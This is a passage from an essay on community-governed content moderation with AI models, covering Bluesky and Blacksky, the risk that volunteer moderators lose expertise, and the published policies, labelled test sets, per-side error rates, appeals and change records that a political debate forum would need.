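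A community can escape its host's rules more easily than it can escape the law. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) apply only to Bluesky's app and services, and other apps on the network set their own terms. Blacksky built the software to run its own app, which let it readmit a banned user. But few communities have even one developer, and Blacksky's team says that one developer could not have done this alone without AI coding tools. Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025), in *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input*, also identify the cost of the work as an obstacle to moderation by many independent groups. Bluesky once offered labelling services $500 grants from a $10,000 fund, but *Labeling Services Microgrants* says it stopped accepting applications in 2025.

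### What moderators lose when a model enforces the rules

Neumann and colleagues object to handing enforcement to a model, even if the community wrote the policy. Volunteer moderators learn what their rules mean by applying them. They discuss hard cases, and those discussions change how they read the rules and decide later cases. If a model takes over the cases, moderators lose this expertise and the community has fewer of the discussions through which its norms develop.

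The rules may change to suit the software. If a model kept removing sarcastic posts from the debate forum, its moderators might eventually ban sarcasm because that is easier than fixing the prompt. The community's rules would then depend on what its model can apply, and they might change again with a new model. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret so that nobody can exploit it, which leaves members unable to discuss the text that governs them. And a model cannot be held accountable for a decision, which is the main reason Neumann and colleagues want it only to assist people.

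Neumann and colleagues argue this without having compared communities before and after they adopted a model. The argument is still plausible, because people generally get worse at tasks they stop doing. But it omits some drawbacks of purely human moderation. Blacksky says in its proposal that its moderators face more harassment and abuse every day than they can review, and that repeated exposure harms them. Such a backlog also leaves moderators little time for thoughtful discussion.

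Many of the WhatsApp admins would let software count violations and spot trends but wanted to approach offenders themselves, particularly friends and relatives. Some preferred to have the software approach offenders. A woman who runs a large group of mostly male students said that a warning from the AI would spare her the harassment that her own messages might provoke.

A community could keep its moderators in practice by having them judge a random sample of posts before they see the model's verdicts. They would then discuss the posts on which they disagreed with the model or with one another. This would preserve some of the experience that Neumann and colleagues fear moderators will lose, and show how well the model is working.

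### What the debate forum would need

If the debate forum wants a model to apply a standard that both sides can contest, it needs a published policy, a test set labelled by members, error rates for each viewpoint, appeals reviewed by a person, a record of changes, and the ability to switch to another model.

The forum should publish the whole prompt, including its definitions, exceptions and default. Blacksky's policy is a useful example of the detail required, since it says that quoting a slur to condemn it is not harassment. Keeping the prompt secret would gain the forum little, because a member who studies the ban on insulting voters and writes posts it narrowly allows is still following the rule, and members can report anyone who words a post to trick the model.

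For the test set, members label real posts under that policy without seeing who wrote them. They also mark which party each post favours, so the forum doesn't have to keep a register of its members' politics. The set has to be fairly large to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the model wrongly removes 5 percent of one side's permitted posts and 8 percent of the other's. With 300 permitted posts from each side, that is 15 mistakes against 24, and a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in seven even if the model treated both sides alike. With 1,000 from each side, it is 50 against 80, and a gap at least that wide would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred.

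If three members judge each of those 2,000 posts, the forum needs 6,000 judgements, or 100 each from 60 members. It also needs enough rule-breaking posts to measure recall for insults to each party. The labellers should include equal numbers from both sides, and the forum should keep both judgements where the sides disagree. It can then publish the model's error rates measured against each side's judgements.

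Any member whose post the model removes should be able to appeal to a person who took no part in the decision. European law already requires something similar of all but the smallest platforms. For posts about the parties, the forum could have one moderator from each side hear the appeal and restore the post if the two disagree, in keeping with its rule that whatever the policy doesn't forbid is allowed. Members also need to know when there is a decision they can appeal. Until recently, Bluesky sent notices only about its most serious decisions, and it could not reach people whose accounts were on independent servers. In October, *Introducing the moderation inbox* (Rodericks, 2026) announced that users would see reports, penalties and appeals in one place inside the app.

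The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of a model's mistakes. Suppose the model removes 1,000 posts and is wrong about 200. If only 50 authors appeal and moderators restore 40 posts, the forum could report that moderators reversed 4 percent of removals, when 20 percent were wrong. One political side may also appeal more readily than the other. Moderators should check a random sample of removals, whether or not anyone appealed.

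The record of changes should show each new wording, the model's version, who approved the change, and how many verdicts on the test set it altered for each party. Suppose moderators shorten the definition of an insult and 30 verdicts change, and 26 of them now leave up insults aimed at the same party. Members would see this before the new wording took effect and could demand a vote.

Finally, the forum should keep the policy, the test set and the record on its own computers, and run a rival model on the test set once or twice a year. Then it can leave a vendor that changes its model or closes, as Perspective's users now must. An open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can serve as a backup. *CoPE* (2025) describes another, which also reads a written policy and is small enough to run without an expensive graphics card. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) found that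 open and commercial models overlapped in accuracy on Bluesky's rules.

A small forum may not find 60 members willing to label posts for the test set. Without it, the forum can't tell whether a model treats both parties' supporters alike. It could still use the model to sort the review queue, but its moderators should remove posts themselves.
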